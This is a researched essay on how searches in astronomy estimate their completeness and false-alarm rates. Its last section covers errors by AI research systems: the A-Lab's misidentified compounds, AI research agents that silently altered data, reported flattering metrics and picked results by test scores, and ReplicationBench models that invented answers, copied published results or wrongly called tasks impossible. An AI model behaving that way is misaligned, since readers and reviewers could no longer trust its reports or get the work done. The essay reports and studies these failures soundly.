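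False candidates distort the result because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If A's list in the example also contained 100 artefacts, the estimated total would rise from 600 to 750. Mateu and colleagues therefore discarded 53,740 suspicious stars, almost a quarter of the Gaia catalogue, before comparing the lists. Losing some real stars did not distort the result, since the method measures the completeness of whatever list is used.

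The two searches must also be independent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which began with the problem of two people looking for papers to include in a literature survey, defines this as one searcher's success with an item not affecting the other's chance of finding it. For a whole population this is not enough, because some events are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 bright events, of which each search finds 90, and 100 faint ones, of which each finds 10. If the searches are independent within each group, they share 81 bright events and 1 faint one. The combined estimate is

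$$\frac{100 \times 100}{82} \approx 122$$

although there are 200 events. Calculating the two groups separately gives $90 \times 90/81 = 100$ and $10 \times 10/1 = 100$, which is correct. Mateu and colleagues likewise made separate estimates for different parts of the sky and different distances.

Grouping doesn't help with events that neither search can find. If the sky in the first example contained another 400 events invisible to both searches, the counts would still be 400, 300 and 200, and the estimate would still be 600 instead of 1,000. *An Observational Limit on the Dwarf Galaxy Population of the Local Group* compares a 1997 examination of 211 photographic plates with a 2000 examination of the same plates. Three years were enough for the examiners to forget what they had seen the first time, but a galaxy too faint to show on the plates would be missed both times, so the comparison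 can cover only galaxies that the plates show.

Classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share blind spots. The developers of the five Euclid networks worked independently but drew on the same pool of simulated lenses, real lenses and non-lenses. The published overlaps make it possible to test the formula, because the test area was known to contain at least 627 lens entries. The table shows how many of them were in each network's top 2,000. (The paper labels these counts as top 10,000, but they match its results for the top 2,000.)

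| Pair of networks | Found by each | Found by both | Expected overlap if independent | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroVink and a Zoobot ensemble | 399 and 422 | 317 | 269 | 531 |
| Zoobot and a four-layer network | 272 and 153 | 98 | 66 | 425 |
| An eight-network ensemble and the four-layer network | 217 and 153 | 110 | 53 | 302 |

All three estimates are too low, and the last is less than half the known number. The estimate from the first pair implies that the two best networks together missed only 27 entries, but they missed at least 123. The fourth column assumes a total of exactly 627. If the true total is higher, independent networks would share even fewer entries, so the real overlaps are further from independence than the table shows.

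Shared training data may not be the only cause, since a bright, complete ring is easy for any network to recognise. But Vincken and colleagues found that most of the networks ranked lenses with rounder mass distributions higher, so if one network misses an elongated lens, the others are more likely to miss it too.

A comparison is more informative if the second search uses a different kind of evidence. Astronomers in the SLACS survey discovered lenses from their spectra. Acevedo Barroso and colleagues note that many of these lenses are so compact that experts don't recognise them in images from the Dark Energy Survey. An estimate based on the overlap between two image searches, or between a network and human inspectors, would leave out such lenses. A comparison with SLACS would reveal them, but it could overestimate the total, because spectra favour compact lenses and images favour wide ones,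 so the two lists would share fewer objects than independent searches would. *A new assessment of the completeness of quasar surveys* also warns that the formula produces a very large total when two long lists have few objects in common.

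## Measuring how many detections are false

Astronomers also need to know how many of a search's candidates are false, but can rarely check them all. One solution is to run the same search on data that keep the real noise but can't contain a real signal. Anything the search reports there is a false alarm, so the count shows how many to expect in the original data.

Simulated noise is a poor substitute for recorded noise, although it also contains no signals. In Schäfer and colleagues' mock data challenge, most of the machine-learning searches were less sensitive in real noise than in simulated noise. Nagarajan and Messenger add that nobody can accurately model noise whose origin is unknown. It is safer to start from recorded data and disrupt the feature that distinguishes a signal from noise. A merger of black holes reaches two detectors almost simultaneously, so searches for mergers disrupt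 the timing between detectors. A planet dims its star at regular intervals, so searches for planets disrupt that regularity.

### Time shifts and the first gravitational wave

A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the LIGO detectors at Hanford and Livingston. The standard search, PyCBC, therefore looks for pairs of triggers, one from each detector, no more than 15 milliseconds apart. A trigger is a moment when a detector's data match a precomputed signal, and both triggers in a pair must match the same signal. The extra 5 milliseconds allow for timing errors in weak signals. Noise can also produce such a pair if unrelated glitches happen to coincide.

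To find out how often, PyCBC adds 0.1 seconds to the times of all the triggers from one detector and looks for pairs again. Any pair it now finds was really at least 85 milliseconds apart, too far for a single wave to have caused it. The program then repeats this with shifts of 0.2 seconds, 0.3 seconds and so on. Each shift provides another stretch of background as long as the original observation. An observation of length $T$ allows about $T/\delta$ shifts of step $\delta$, so the total background is

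$$T_b \approx \frac{T^2}{\delta}$$

*GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to the first detection, a signal that arrived on 14 September 2015. The team had 16 days of usable data from both detectors, or about 1.4 million seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives roughly 606,000 years of background, and the team's own figure is 608,000.

Nothing in those 608,000 years ranked as high as the signal. PyCBC had sorted its precomputed signals into three classes, each of which could raise a false alarm, so the team multiplied the rate by three. The result was a false-alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years. For one class, the probability that noise would produce such an event during the observation is

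$$F = 1 - \exp\left[-\frac{T\,(1+n_b)}{T_b}\right]$$

where $n_b$ is the number of background events that rank above the candidate. Here $n_b$ was zero, and the added 1 prevents the formula from giving a probability of zero. The result is 7 × 10⁻⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ after allowing for the three classes. That is 1 in 5 million, which physicists express as 5.1 standard deviations.

These figures are only limits because no background event matched the signal, so the true false-alarm rate could be far lower. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) reports that three times as much data lowered the limit to 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in 1.7 million years. The new limit is about eight times lower, close to the factor of nine expected from $T^2$, although the team had also regrouped the precomputed signals.

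The calculation is valid only if nobody adjusts the search to favour a candidate they have already seen. Abbott and colleagues had chosen PyCBC's settings using earlier data, and they froze those settings when a separate rapid search flagged the event.

The same 16 days contained a weaker candidate, recorded on 12 October. PyCBC estimated that noise would produce one this strong every 2.3 years, so noise alone would produce at least one in 2 percent of observations of this length. This doesn't mean the candidate had a 98 percent chance of being real, because that chance also depends on how often mergers of that strength occur, just as the purity of a lens search depends on prevalence. The team found no instrumental cause but did not claim a detection.

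### What time shifts can miss

The method assumes that noise in one detector is unrelated to noise in the other. If a powerful lightning strike disturbed both at once, for example, it would create a pair in the original data, but a shift would separate the two halves, as it does with a real signal. The estimated background would then be too low. LIGO guards against this with the environmental sensors at each site.

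All 608,000 years also come from the same 16 days of noise. Abbott and colleagues checked whether successive shifts behave like separate experiments by comparing their counts of background events. The variance of the differences was 1.996, close to the 2 expected from independent counts. This supports treating each shift as new background, but shifting can't add a kind of glitch that didn't occur in those 16 days. A glitch that happens about once a year had a 4 percent chance of being included.

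Real signals can also contaminate the background. After a time shift, the part of a real signal recorded at Hanford may line up with noise at Livingston, and the search counts the pair as a false alarm. This error is conservative because it makes the event look less significant than it is. Once the team had accepted the September signal as real, they removed it from the background before assessing the October candidate.

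A second search program, GstLAL, estimated the background without shifts, using triggers that appeared in only one detector. It gave a false-alarm probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the September signal, more than 10,000 times lower than PyCBC's limit. This estimate assumed that noise was equally likely to match any of about a thousand similar precomputed signals. Without that assumption, the lowest probability GstLAL could establish was about 10⁻⁸. The team quoted PyCBC's more cautious figure.

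### Kepler's three tests

A single telescope produces only one record, so there is no second one to shift. NASA's Kepler space telescope watched about 200,000 stars for four years and measured their brightness roughly every half hour. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, so software searched for dips that repeat at equal intervals. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes the final catalogue, which started from 32,534 such detections. A program called the Robovetter accepted 4,034 of them as planet candidates.

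Planets with long orbits are the hardest to tell from noise. A planet with a year-long orbit passes in front of its star only about four times in four years, so a few unrelated drops in brightness can line up and look like a planet. The telescope also produced yearly artefacts. It rolled about every 90 days to keep its solar panels facing the sun, which moved each star to a different part of the detector and back again after the telescope's 372-day orbit. Some parts of the detector were noisy, and the detections have a large spike at 372 days, close to the orbital period of a planet like Earth.

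The team tested the Robovetter with three kinds of altered data:

- **Injection.** They added simulated transits to the pixels of 146,294 stars. The Robovetter accepted 85.2 percent of those that the search software had detected, which gives the vetting part of the selection function.
- **Inversion.** They turned the light curves upside down, so that dips became bumps. The software looks only for dips, so it should no longer find planets, but noise that rises and falls symmetrically still triggers it.
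- **Scrambling.** They cut the data into year-long blocks and put the fourth year first, followed by the third, second and first. Transits no longer line up from one year to the next, but noise within each block is unchanged.

The team pooled the inverted and scrambled sets because each misses some kinds of false alarm. A cosmic ray can suddenly lower a pixel's sensitivity, and inversion turns that drop into a rise, which the software ignores. Scrambling makes the yearly artefacts less likely to line up at 372 days.

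They first removed every star with a known planet candidate and every pair of stars that eclipse each other. The Robovetter easily rejects upside-down transits, so keeping these stars would have overstated how well it rejects noise. They also removed systems in which a real brightening would look like a transit after inversion. That left 28,735 artificial false alarms. The Robovetter rejected 99.6 percent of them and wrongly accepted 119.

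### From rejected noise to a reliable catalogue

That percentage is not the share of candidates that are planets. To get from one to the other, Thompson and colleagues use

$$R = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{FP}}}{N_{\text{PC}}}\times\frac{1-E}{E}$$

$R$ is the reliability, the fraction of candidates not caused by noise or the star's own variability. $N_{\text{PC}}$ is the number of detections in the real data that the Robovetter accepts as planet candidates, and $N_{\text{FP}}$ is the number it rejects as false positives. $E$ is the Robovetter's effectiveness, the fraction of false alarms it rejects, measured on the inverted and scrambled data.

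The formula follows from a short count. If the Robovetter rejects a fraction $E$ of all false alarms, and it has rejected $N_{\text{FP}}$, then the data contain $N_{\text{FP}}/E$ in total. The number that slipped through is

$$\frac{N_{\text{FP}}}{E} - N_{\text{FP}} = N_{\text{FP}}\,\frac{1-E}{E}$$

To get the fraction of candidates that are false, divide the estimated number of false alarms among them by the total number of candidates. The estimate treats every rejected detection as a false alarm, which is nearly true where detections caused by noise greatly outnumber those caused by planets.

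Suppose the Robovetter rejects 1,000 detections and accepts 100. With an effectiveness of 0.99, about 10 false alarms have slipped through:

$$R = 1 - \frac{1{,}000}{100}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.90$$

With an effectiveness of 0.95, there are about 53:

$$R = 1 - \frac{1{,}000}{100}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.47$$

Lowering the effectiveness by four percentage points changes the result from a mostly sound catalogue to one that is more than half noise. At an effectiveness of 0.90, the formula gives −0.11, which is impossible. A negative result means that the measured effectiveness is too low, because the artificial false alarms were harder to reject than the real ones.

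For the whole Kepler catalogue, the formula gives a reliability of 97 percent. But most of those candidates have short orbits and many transits. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, the Robovetter rejected roughly fifty detections for each one it accepted, so the result depends heavily on the exact effectiveness:

| Artificial false alarms used | Effectiveness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
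| Inverted only | 98.5% | 24% |
| Scrambled only | 99.1% | 51% |
| Both | 98.8% | 37% |

Both kinds of signal-free data are reasonable, but three-quarters of these candidates are noise according to one and half are noise according to the other. When the team repeatedly drew random halves of the pooled set, the reliability varied by only about 8 percentage points, so most of the difference comes from the kinds of noise that each method preserves. The team also compared how often real and artificial false alarms failed each of the Robovetter's checks. The proportions mostly agreed but differed by as much as 40 percent at some periods, and the team found no clear way to turn these differences into an error bar.

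Reliability here accounts only for false detections caused by noise and stellar variability. It does not account for pairs of eclipsing stars, which can also produce regular dips, because inversion and scrambling remove those dips along with the planets'.

The Robovetter also gives each detection a score, so users can choose a stricter list. Keeping only long-period, weak detections with scores above 0.6 raises the reliability to 85 percent and leaves completeness above 50 percent. The number of real planets that the Robovetter received can then be estimated as

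$$\hat{N} = N_{\text{PC}}\,\frac{R}{C}$$

where $C$ is its completeness. Thompson and colleagues found that this estimate changed by only about one standard error whichever score they used as the threshold. That is reassuring, since a serious error in $R$ or $C$ would probably have made the estimate drift. Without a measured reliability, the uncertainty can be enormous. In an earlier analysis of Kepler data, the estimated number of small planets with Earth-like orbits changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether a few candidates were real.

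### How reliable expert graders are

Because the Robovetter is a program, the team could apply the same rules to tens of thousands of artificial detections. Human graders make the final decisions in searches for gravitational lenses, and they can't look at that many images. There is also no obvious way to alter a picture of a galaxy that would remove any lensing but keep the spirals and mergers that look like it. Researchers instead measure graders' errors by showing them images with known answers.

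In *The impact of human expert visual inspection*, Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2023) had 55 people, mostly lensing researchers, classify 1,489 images from the Dark Energy Survey. The set included 300 simulated lenses, 11 lenses confirmed by their spectra and 450 non-lenses. Participants received no tutorial and chose between "certain lens", "probable lens", "probably not a lens" and "very unlikely".

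The graders rarely mistook an ordinary galaxy for a lens. Of the "certain lens" votes on images with known answers, 99 percent were correct, and no non-lens had an average score above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 20 percent of the "very unlikely" votes went to lenses. The best graders recognised about 60 percent of the lenses while making few false identifications, and more pessimistic graders recognised half as many.

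The graders seldom recognised a lens with an Einstein radius below 1.2 arcseconds, because the telescope's blur merges a small ring with the galaxy inside it. For this reason, they classified most of the 11 confirmed lenses as non-lenses. About 40 percent of the lenses in an earlier forecast for the survey are below that radius.

A neural network recognised about 1.6 times as many of the simulated lenses as the people did, and most of the extra ones were small. This probably exaggerates the network's advantage, because it was trained on similar simulations, but the network also gave high scores to some of the 11 confirmed lenses. Human vetting can therefore discard real lenses that a network has found.

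The low rate of false identifications also warrants some caution, because the test left out spiral and ring galaxies, which are often mistaken for lenses, and because lenses made up about 40 percent of the images with known answers. By Bayes' rule, if a grader had the same error rates but only one image in 100 was a lens, a single "certain lens" vote would be right only around 60 percent of the time.

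Participants also saw 105 of the images twice, at random points in the test. They gave the same answer 73 percent of the time and chose an adjacent category 25 percent of the time. Experience, academic rank and confidence did not predict how well someone would do. Rojas and colleagues recommend averaging the independent grades of at least six people. For doubtful images, the typical difference between a team's average and the average of all participants was 0.17 with two graders, 0.12 with four and 0.07 with eight. Averaging can't correct an error that all the graders share, so a larger team would still miss most of the small lenses.

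Graders in other searches also disagreed over doubtful images. In *Strong lensing in UNIONS* (2021), graders agreed best on the most striking lenses, but their overall agreement was low despite written guidelines. *Discovering Strong Gravitational Lenses in the Dark Energy Survey* (2025) reports relatively large differences between the eight experts' highest and lowest scores for candidates in the "maybe" category.

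Some of this disagreement arises because some graders are consistently more generous than others. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (2025) describes a correction for the first Euclid search that compares each expert's average grade with the average that other experts gave the same galaxies, then subtracts the difference from that expert's grades. The correction had little effect, probably because ten experts had graded each galaxy and their biases largely cancelled out. Holloway and colleagues also calibrated the graders in the 2026 Euclid search, but still describe the grading as subjective.

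Researchers can also use test images to identify poor graders during a real search. In *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine B*, Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2025) asked experts to inspect 11,660 Euclid images of massive galaxies, with simulated lenses and known non-lenses mixed in. In the first round, one of the 25 experts recognised fewer than half of the simulated lenses, and fewer than half of that expert's selections were lenses, so the team discarded that expert's classifications. In the second round, they excluded four people, three for too many false identifications and one for missing too many lenses.

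The planted lenses were also meant to keep the inspectors motivated by showing them a lens every 10 to 15 images. The team expected only about 32 lenses among the 11,660 real galaxies, or roughly one in 360. The frequent planted lenses may also have made the inspectors more willing to see lenses in other images. The simulations did not always look different from real galaxies, since 34 real images were each flagged as a simulation by at least one expert.

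### Independent follow-up

Even perfect agreement among graders wouldn't prove that a candidate is real, because they all look at the same image. Lines stresses that the grades in the 2026 Euclid catalogue express confidence and do not confirm that a system is a lens. Confirmation generally requires a spectrum. If the arc has a higher redshift than the galaxy inside it, the arc is a separate, more distant object and not a spiral arm, which would have the same redshift as the rest of its galaxy.

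Few of the catalogue's 15,072 candidates have such a spectrum. Euclid can record spectra, but the arc and the galaxy are so close that their light usually overlaps. Most candidates therefore need to be observed with another telescope.

The results so far are good for the best candidates. Rojas and colleagues' 2023 study cites a campaign that targeted 79 candidates, confirmed 53 as lenses and ruled out four. Another 20 were likely lenses for which the observers could not measure both redshifts, and two gave no redshift. Of the 57 resolved cases, 93 percent were lenses. If every unresolved case were false, the figure would be 67 percent.

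The 2025 Euclid study shows why so many cases remain unresolved. Its inspectors found 78 candidates, 38 of grade A and 40 of grade B. The team observed 12 of the grade A candidates with the 5-metre telescope at Palomar Observatory in California and confirmed five. For the other seven, they did not measure the redshift of the supposed background galaxy, which may have been too faint or may have had no strong features at the observed wavelengths. Archival spectra from DESI confirmed one candidate, helped to rule out another and were ambiguous for a third.

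The team also used software to check whether a plausible distribution of mass could reproduce each image. Modelling 53 candidates supported 38 as lenses, ruled out six grade B candidates and failed for the other nine. This is a useful test of whether the arcs make physical sense, but it relies on the same images that the experts graded.

Observers tend to choose the most promising candidates, so their success rate is probably higher than the purity of the whole list. A random sample would avoid this bias. If 74 of 100 randomly chosen candidates were real, the estimated purity would be 74 percent, with a 95 percent margin of about 9 percentage points. Candidates that observers couldn't confirm or rule out would widen that range.

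Follow-up also provided a check on Kepler's Robovetter, which had accepted 106 (3.9 percent) of the 2,713 detections that astronomers had already certified as false. Most of these 106 were strong signals, and the most common reason for certifying them as false was evidence of eclipsing stars, sometimes from other telescopes. Inversion and scrambling can't measure this kind of error. The Robovetter also rejected 44 of 2,279 confirmed planets. Most of these rejections were clearly wrong, but astronomers had confirmed many of the planets only by a statistical argument. Thompson and colleagues advise re-examining three of them because the rejected signals seemed to come from somewhere other than the target star.

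Follow-up sometimes finds nothing. In 2023, Peter Ma and colleagues published a machine-learning search for artificial radio signals from 820 nearby stars, using 480 hours of observations from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. They trained their model on simulated signals added to real observations.

The main source of false alarms in such a search is human technology, such as phones and satellites. The telescope therefore alternated between the target star and other parts of the sky, three times each. A transmission from the star should appear only when the telescope points at it, whereas local interference often appears in both positions. The observations away from the star work like signal-free data, but interference can still match the pattern by chance. If it switched on and off at random and was present half the time, it would match all six observations once in 64 cases, and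 a large radio survey records millions of signals.

The search produced eight signals that had the right pattern. None of them reappeared when the team observed the same stars again. This doesn't prove that all eight were interference, because a transmitter might not be on all the time. If one were active 10 percent of the time, there would be an 81 percent chance that two short, well-separated observations would both miss it. But without a second detection, nobody can distinguish such a transmitter from interference that happened to match the pattern, so the eight signals remain unconfirmed.

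## Errors found in AI systems that carry out research

In the searches described so far, software selects candidates and astronomers decide what to claim about them. An AI research system does both, so its errors can go straight into the published claim. In the best-documented case, which comes from chemistry, a network had learned from simulated data that left out a common kind of object, as in several of the sky surveys.

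### How the A-Lab identified compounds

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic compounds as powders. In November 2023 its team reported in Nature that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, a success rate of 71 percent. A correction has since changed some of the paper's numbers and its title, from *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The corrected version describes how the laboratory works.

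People chose the targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They picked compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so, and that were missing from the main database of experimentally known structures. The laboratory then operated largely without human intervention. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and measured the product with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

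A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. These reflections appear as peaks in the measured intensity, and the heights of the peaks depend on the types and positions of the atoms. Chemists use the pattern of peaks to identify a compound, although different structures can have nearly identical patterns.

The A-Lab had no measured diffraction patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from the computed structures. For each compound that might be present, a program generated 200 patterns with random variations that imitated strained crystals, impurities and other imperfections. A convolutional network trained on these patterns then identified the compounds in each product. To estimate confidence, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections randomly switched off, and counted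 how many gave the same answer. A second program performed a Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture should produce and adjusts quantities such as atomic spacing and grain size until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

The computed structures were all ordered, meaning every element had its own fixed positions in the crystal. In many real compounds, two similar metals share the same positions at random. Standard calculations can't represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel, so the database left out these disordered structures. The random variations the team lists don't include mixed metals either. The simulator was therefore misspecified for disordered products, and more simulated patterns would not have helped.

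### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised concerns soon after publication and then joined forces with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, according to Chemistry World (2024). With their co-authors, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they examined all 43 compounds that the A-Lab's team had counted as full or partial successes, including two made with human help. In 36 of these, the target supposedly made up more than half of the product. Some of the 36 had more than one kind of error:

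| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The team refined a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| A disordered version is known, and nothing shows that the product is ordered | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known structures | 3 |

Only one of the 36 had none of these errors, and it too had already appeared in the literature.

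The compound Mg₃NiO₄ is an example of the most common error. (It was one of the two that people had reground and reheated by hand.) In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which should produce an extra peak near 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacked that peak. It looked like a well-studied mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in which the metals are disordered. The atomic spacing in such a mixture changes roughly in proportion to its composition, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, which gives a nickel share of about

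$$\frac{4.214-4.203}{4.214-4.172} \approx 0.26$$

The recipe called for a quarter. The laboratory had combined the ingredients in the right proportions, but the product was not a new compound.

In other cases, the A-Lab's measurements could not have shown whether a compound was ordered or disordered. A compound of lead, tin and antimony has almost the same diffraction pattern in both forms. For a compound of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak that would reveal order lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10.

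The laboratory's internal checks were poorly suited to catching this error. All 100 versions of the network were trained on the same simulated patterns, so they could all give the same wrong answer. Refinement measures how well a proposed structure fits the data, but not whether a known structure would fit just as well. An ordered structure also tends to have more adjustable parameters than the disordered version, which makes it easier to fit.

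Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had correctly made three of its 58 targets and that none of the three was new. Their evidence is limited because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published figures, and they don't call their alternative fits definitive. For many compounds they showed only that the predicted order was unproven, not that it was absent, but the burden of proof was on the team claiming new materials.

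### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder also supplied new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. That evidence doesn't distinguish an ordered compound from its disordered version, because both contain the same elements in the same proportions.

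Nature published a correction on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper, according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese-language book on autonomous scientific discovery. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. This confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had mistakenly been in the training data. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63 percent.

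The A-Lab's error rate therefore depends on which claim is being tested:

| Claim about a reported success | Supported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The product contains the target, ordered or disordered | 36 of 40 | Szymanski and colleagues |
| The product contains the compound as predicted | 3 of 43 | Leeman and colleagues |
| The compound was new to science | 0 of 43 | Leeman and colleagues |

Much of the difference between the first two rows arises because the corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success and the critics do not. The two groups also disagree about what some samples contain. Leeman and colleagues think that several were mixtures of known compounds, while the A-Lab's team found that all 36 patterns could be fitted satisfactorily only with the target included. The first row is still somewhat encouraging for a chemist who wants to know whether the software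 can propose workable recipes, but the third row is more relevant to anyone hoping for new materials.

### Four tests of AI-written research

Chemists found the A-Lab's errors because they could re-examine its diffraction patterns. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, instead gave two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, tasks designed to expose particular errors. Both systems can take a machine-learning project from a task description to a finished paper. According to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai*, the company Sakana AI put the cost of each paper produced by the first version of The AI Scientist at less than $15.

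Every project used the same invented puzzle. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether a sequence of coloured shapes is accepted, and the system had to develop a method that predicts the answer. Because the puzzle was new, neither system could have memorised results for it.

The first experiment tested whether the systems choose easy datasets to make their methods look good. Luo and colleagues gave the systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with random names and in shuffled order, and asked them to choose four. Each dataset came with the best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. In a second set of runs, they left out the scores to remove this clue to difficulty.

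Agent Laboratory mostly ignored the difficulty of the datasets. In 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, and leaving out the scores barely changed this. The AI Scientist v2 chose about evenly among the difficulty levels when it had no scores, but when it had them, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18 to 47 percent.

To test for data leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the test set labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only 80 or 70 percent of the labels, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test data during development.

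Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory had looked at the test labels, but both sometimes changed the data. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or generated its own, and four of those runs reported scores between 97 and 100 percent. Part of the original data would still have contained reversed labels, so the perfect scores probably came from generated data, which in effect replaced a noisy test set with a clean simulation. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed this, and some of those from The AI Scientist v2 didn't disclose its changes either.

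The third experiment used two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many colours. Luo and colleagues placed wrong labels so that the shape measure came out lower in one version of the task and the colour measure in the other. A system that reported only the higher score would switch measures between versions.

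The order in which the instructions listed the measures affected which ones were reported more than the results did. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was higher in that version, but three runs are too few to establish a preference. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting a measure of its own choice. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but many of the papers still left out measures that the task had specified.

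The last experiment tested how the two systems choose which result to publish. Both systems try several methods and use a language model to select the most promising. The researchers took sets of five completed attempts that ranked in the same order on every score. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Researchers are not supposed to use test scores for this decision, and a system that ignored them would make the same choices before and after the reversal. The table shows how often each system chose the best and worst attempts, judged by training and validation scores, in 200 trials per condition.

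| System and attempt chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems followed the test scores, but The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates published results, because real test scores seldom contradict the other scores so completely. As a rough estimate, if five methods all have a true accuracy of 70 percent and the test set has 1,000 examples, chance moves each score by about 1.4 percentage points, and the highest of five independent scores will average 71.7 percent. With 100 methods, it will average 73.6 percent. The real inflation would be smaller, because methods tested on the same examples tend to make some of the same errors.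 But a system that can easily try hundreds of methods could still keep reporting small improvements that don't exist.

### Finding the errors afterwards

Papers written by AI research systems, with varying amounts of human help, have passed peer review at workshops of one leading AI conference and in the main programme of another. Reviewers usually see only the paper, so Luo and colleagues tested how much the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash could find as an auditor from the paper alone. For each of the four failures, the model examined 200 projects, half of which contained the failure. Where natural examples were too rare, the researchers planted the failure by editing the code and logs.

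| Failure | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. A stronger model might learn more from the paper alone, but auditors need other records to see discarded attempts that the paper doesn't mention. The researchers therefore recommend that journals require logs and code.

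Even with full records, this auditor would raise many false alarms. It found 78 percent of the failures and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects, so a flag multiplies the odds of a failure by 2.6. If one project in ten contained the failure, only about 22 percent of the flagged projects would have it. When the auditor has only the paper, a flag multiplies the odds by 1.06, which makes it nearly useless.

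These figures come from two systems running on 2025 models, in one field and on one puzzle. However, the problem with test scores comes from how the systems are built, because the part that selects results has access to those scores. A better language model would not necessarily fix this.

### Repeating published astrophysics

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured a more basic ability of AI systems, reproducing published results. It divided 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most written by an author of the paper in question. The system receives the data and the manuscript with the relevant results removed. It has up to six hours to write the code and submit its numbers, and a task counts as correct only if every number is within a tolerance set by the authors.

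The easiest tasks would take a specialist minutes. One is to count how many stars in a catalogue meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). The hardest would take weeks. One of these is to build a program that calculates gravitational forces among particles, then measure its error.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest of seven models, at 22 percent, and the other six scored between 14 and 19 percent. When harder tasks counted for more, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 19 percent. It completed about 88 percent of the tasks. If "completed" means it submitted an answer, roughly three-quarters of its answers contained at least one wrong number. Its score rose to 39 percent when only its best attempts counted, so it could do many of the tasks, but not reliably. All seven models are from 2025, and these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

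Astrophysicists who read the records of the attempts found three main types of failure. Some models stopped early and wrongly described a task as impossible or too demanding for the computer. The weakest model typically stopped after two minutes, while the best worked for 40. Others made conceptual or procedural mistakes, such as omitting a step that a specialist would include or substituting a simpler method without reporting it. The third type was technical, such as code that ran out of time or memory. Ye and colleagues found that the procedural mistakes were not necessarily obvious to non-experts, which makes them the most worrying for users.

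Some early attempts also contained invented answers, including one that a model claimed to have obtained by "visual inspection". To test how often guesses would be right, the researchers removed the tools for running code and asked the models for their best guesses. The models got between 2 and 8 percent right, presumably from memory. In another test, the researchers left the published results in the manuscript, and some models raised their scores considerably by copying them, often after several failed attempts at the calculation. The final runs, which had better instructions and no published results in the manuscript, showed no sign of guessing or copying.

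### Proofs and experiments

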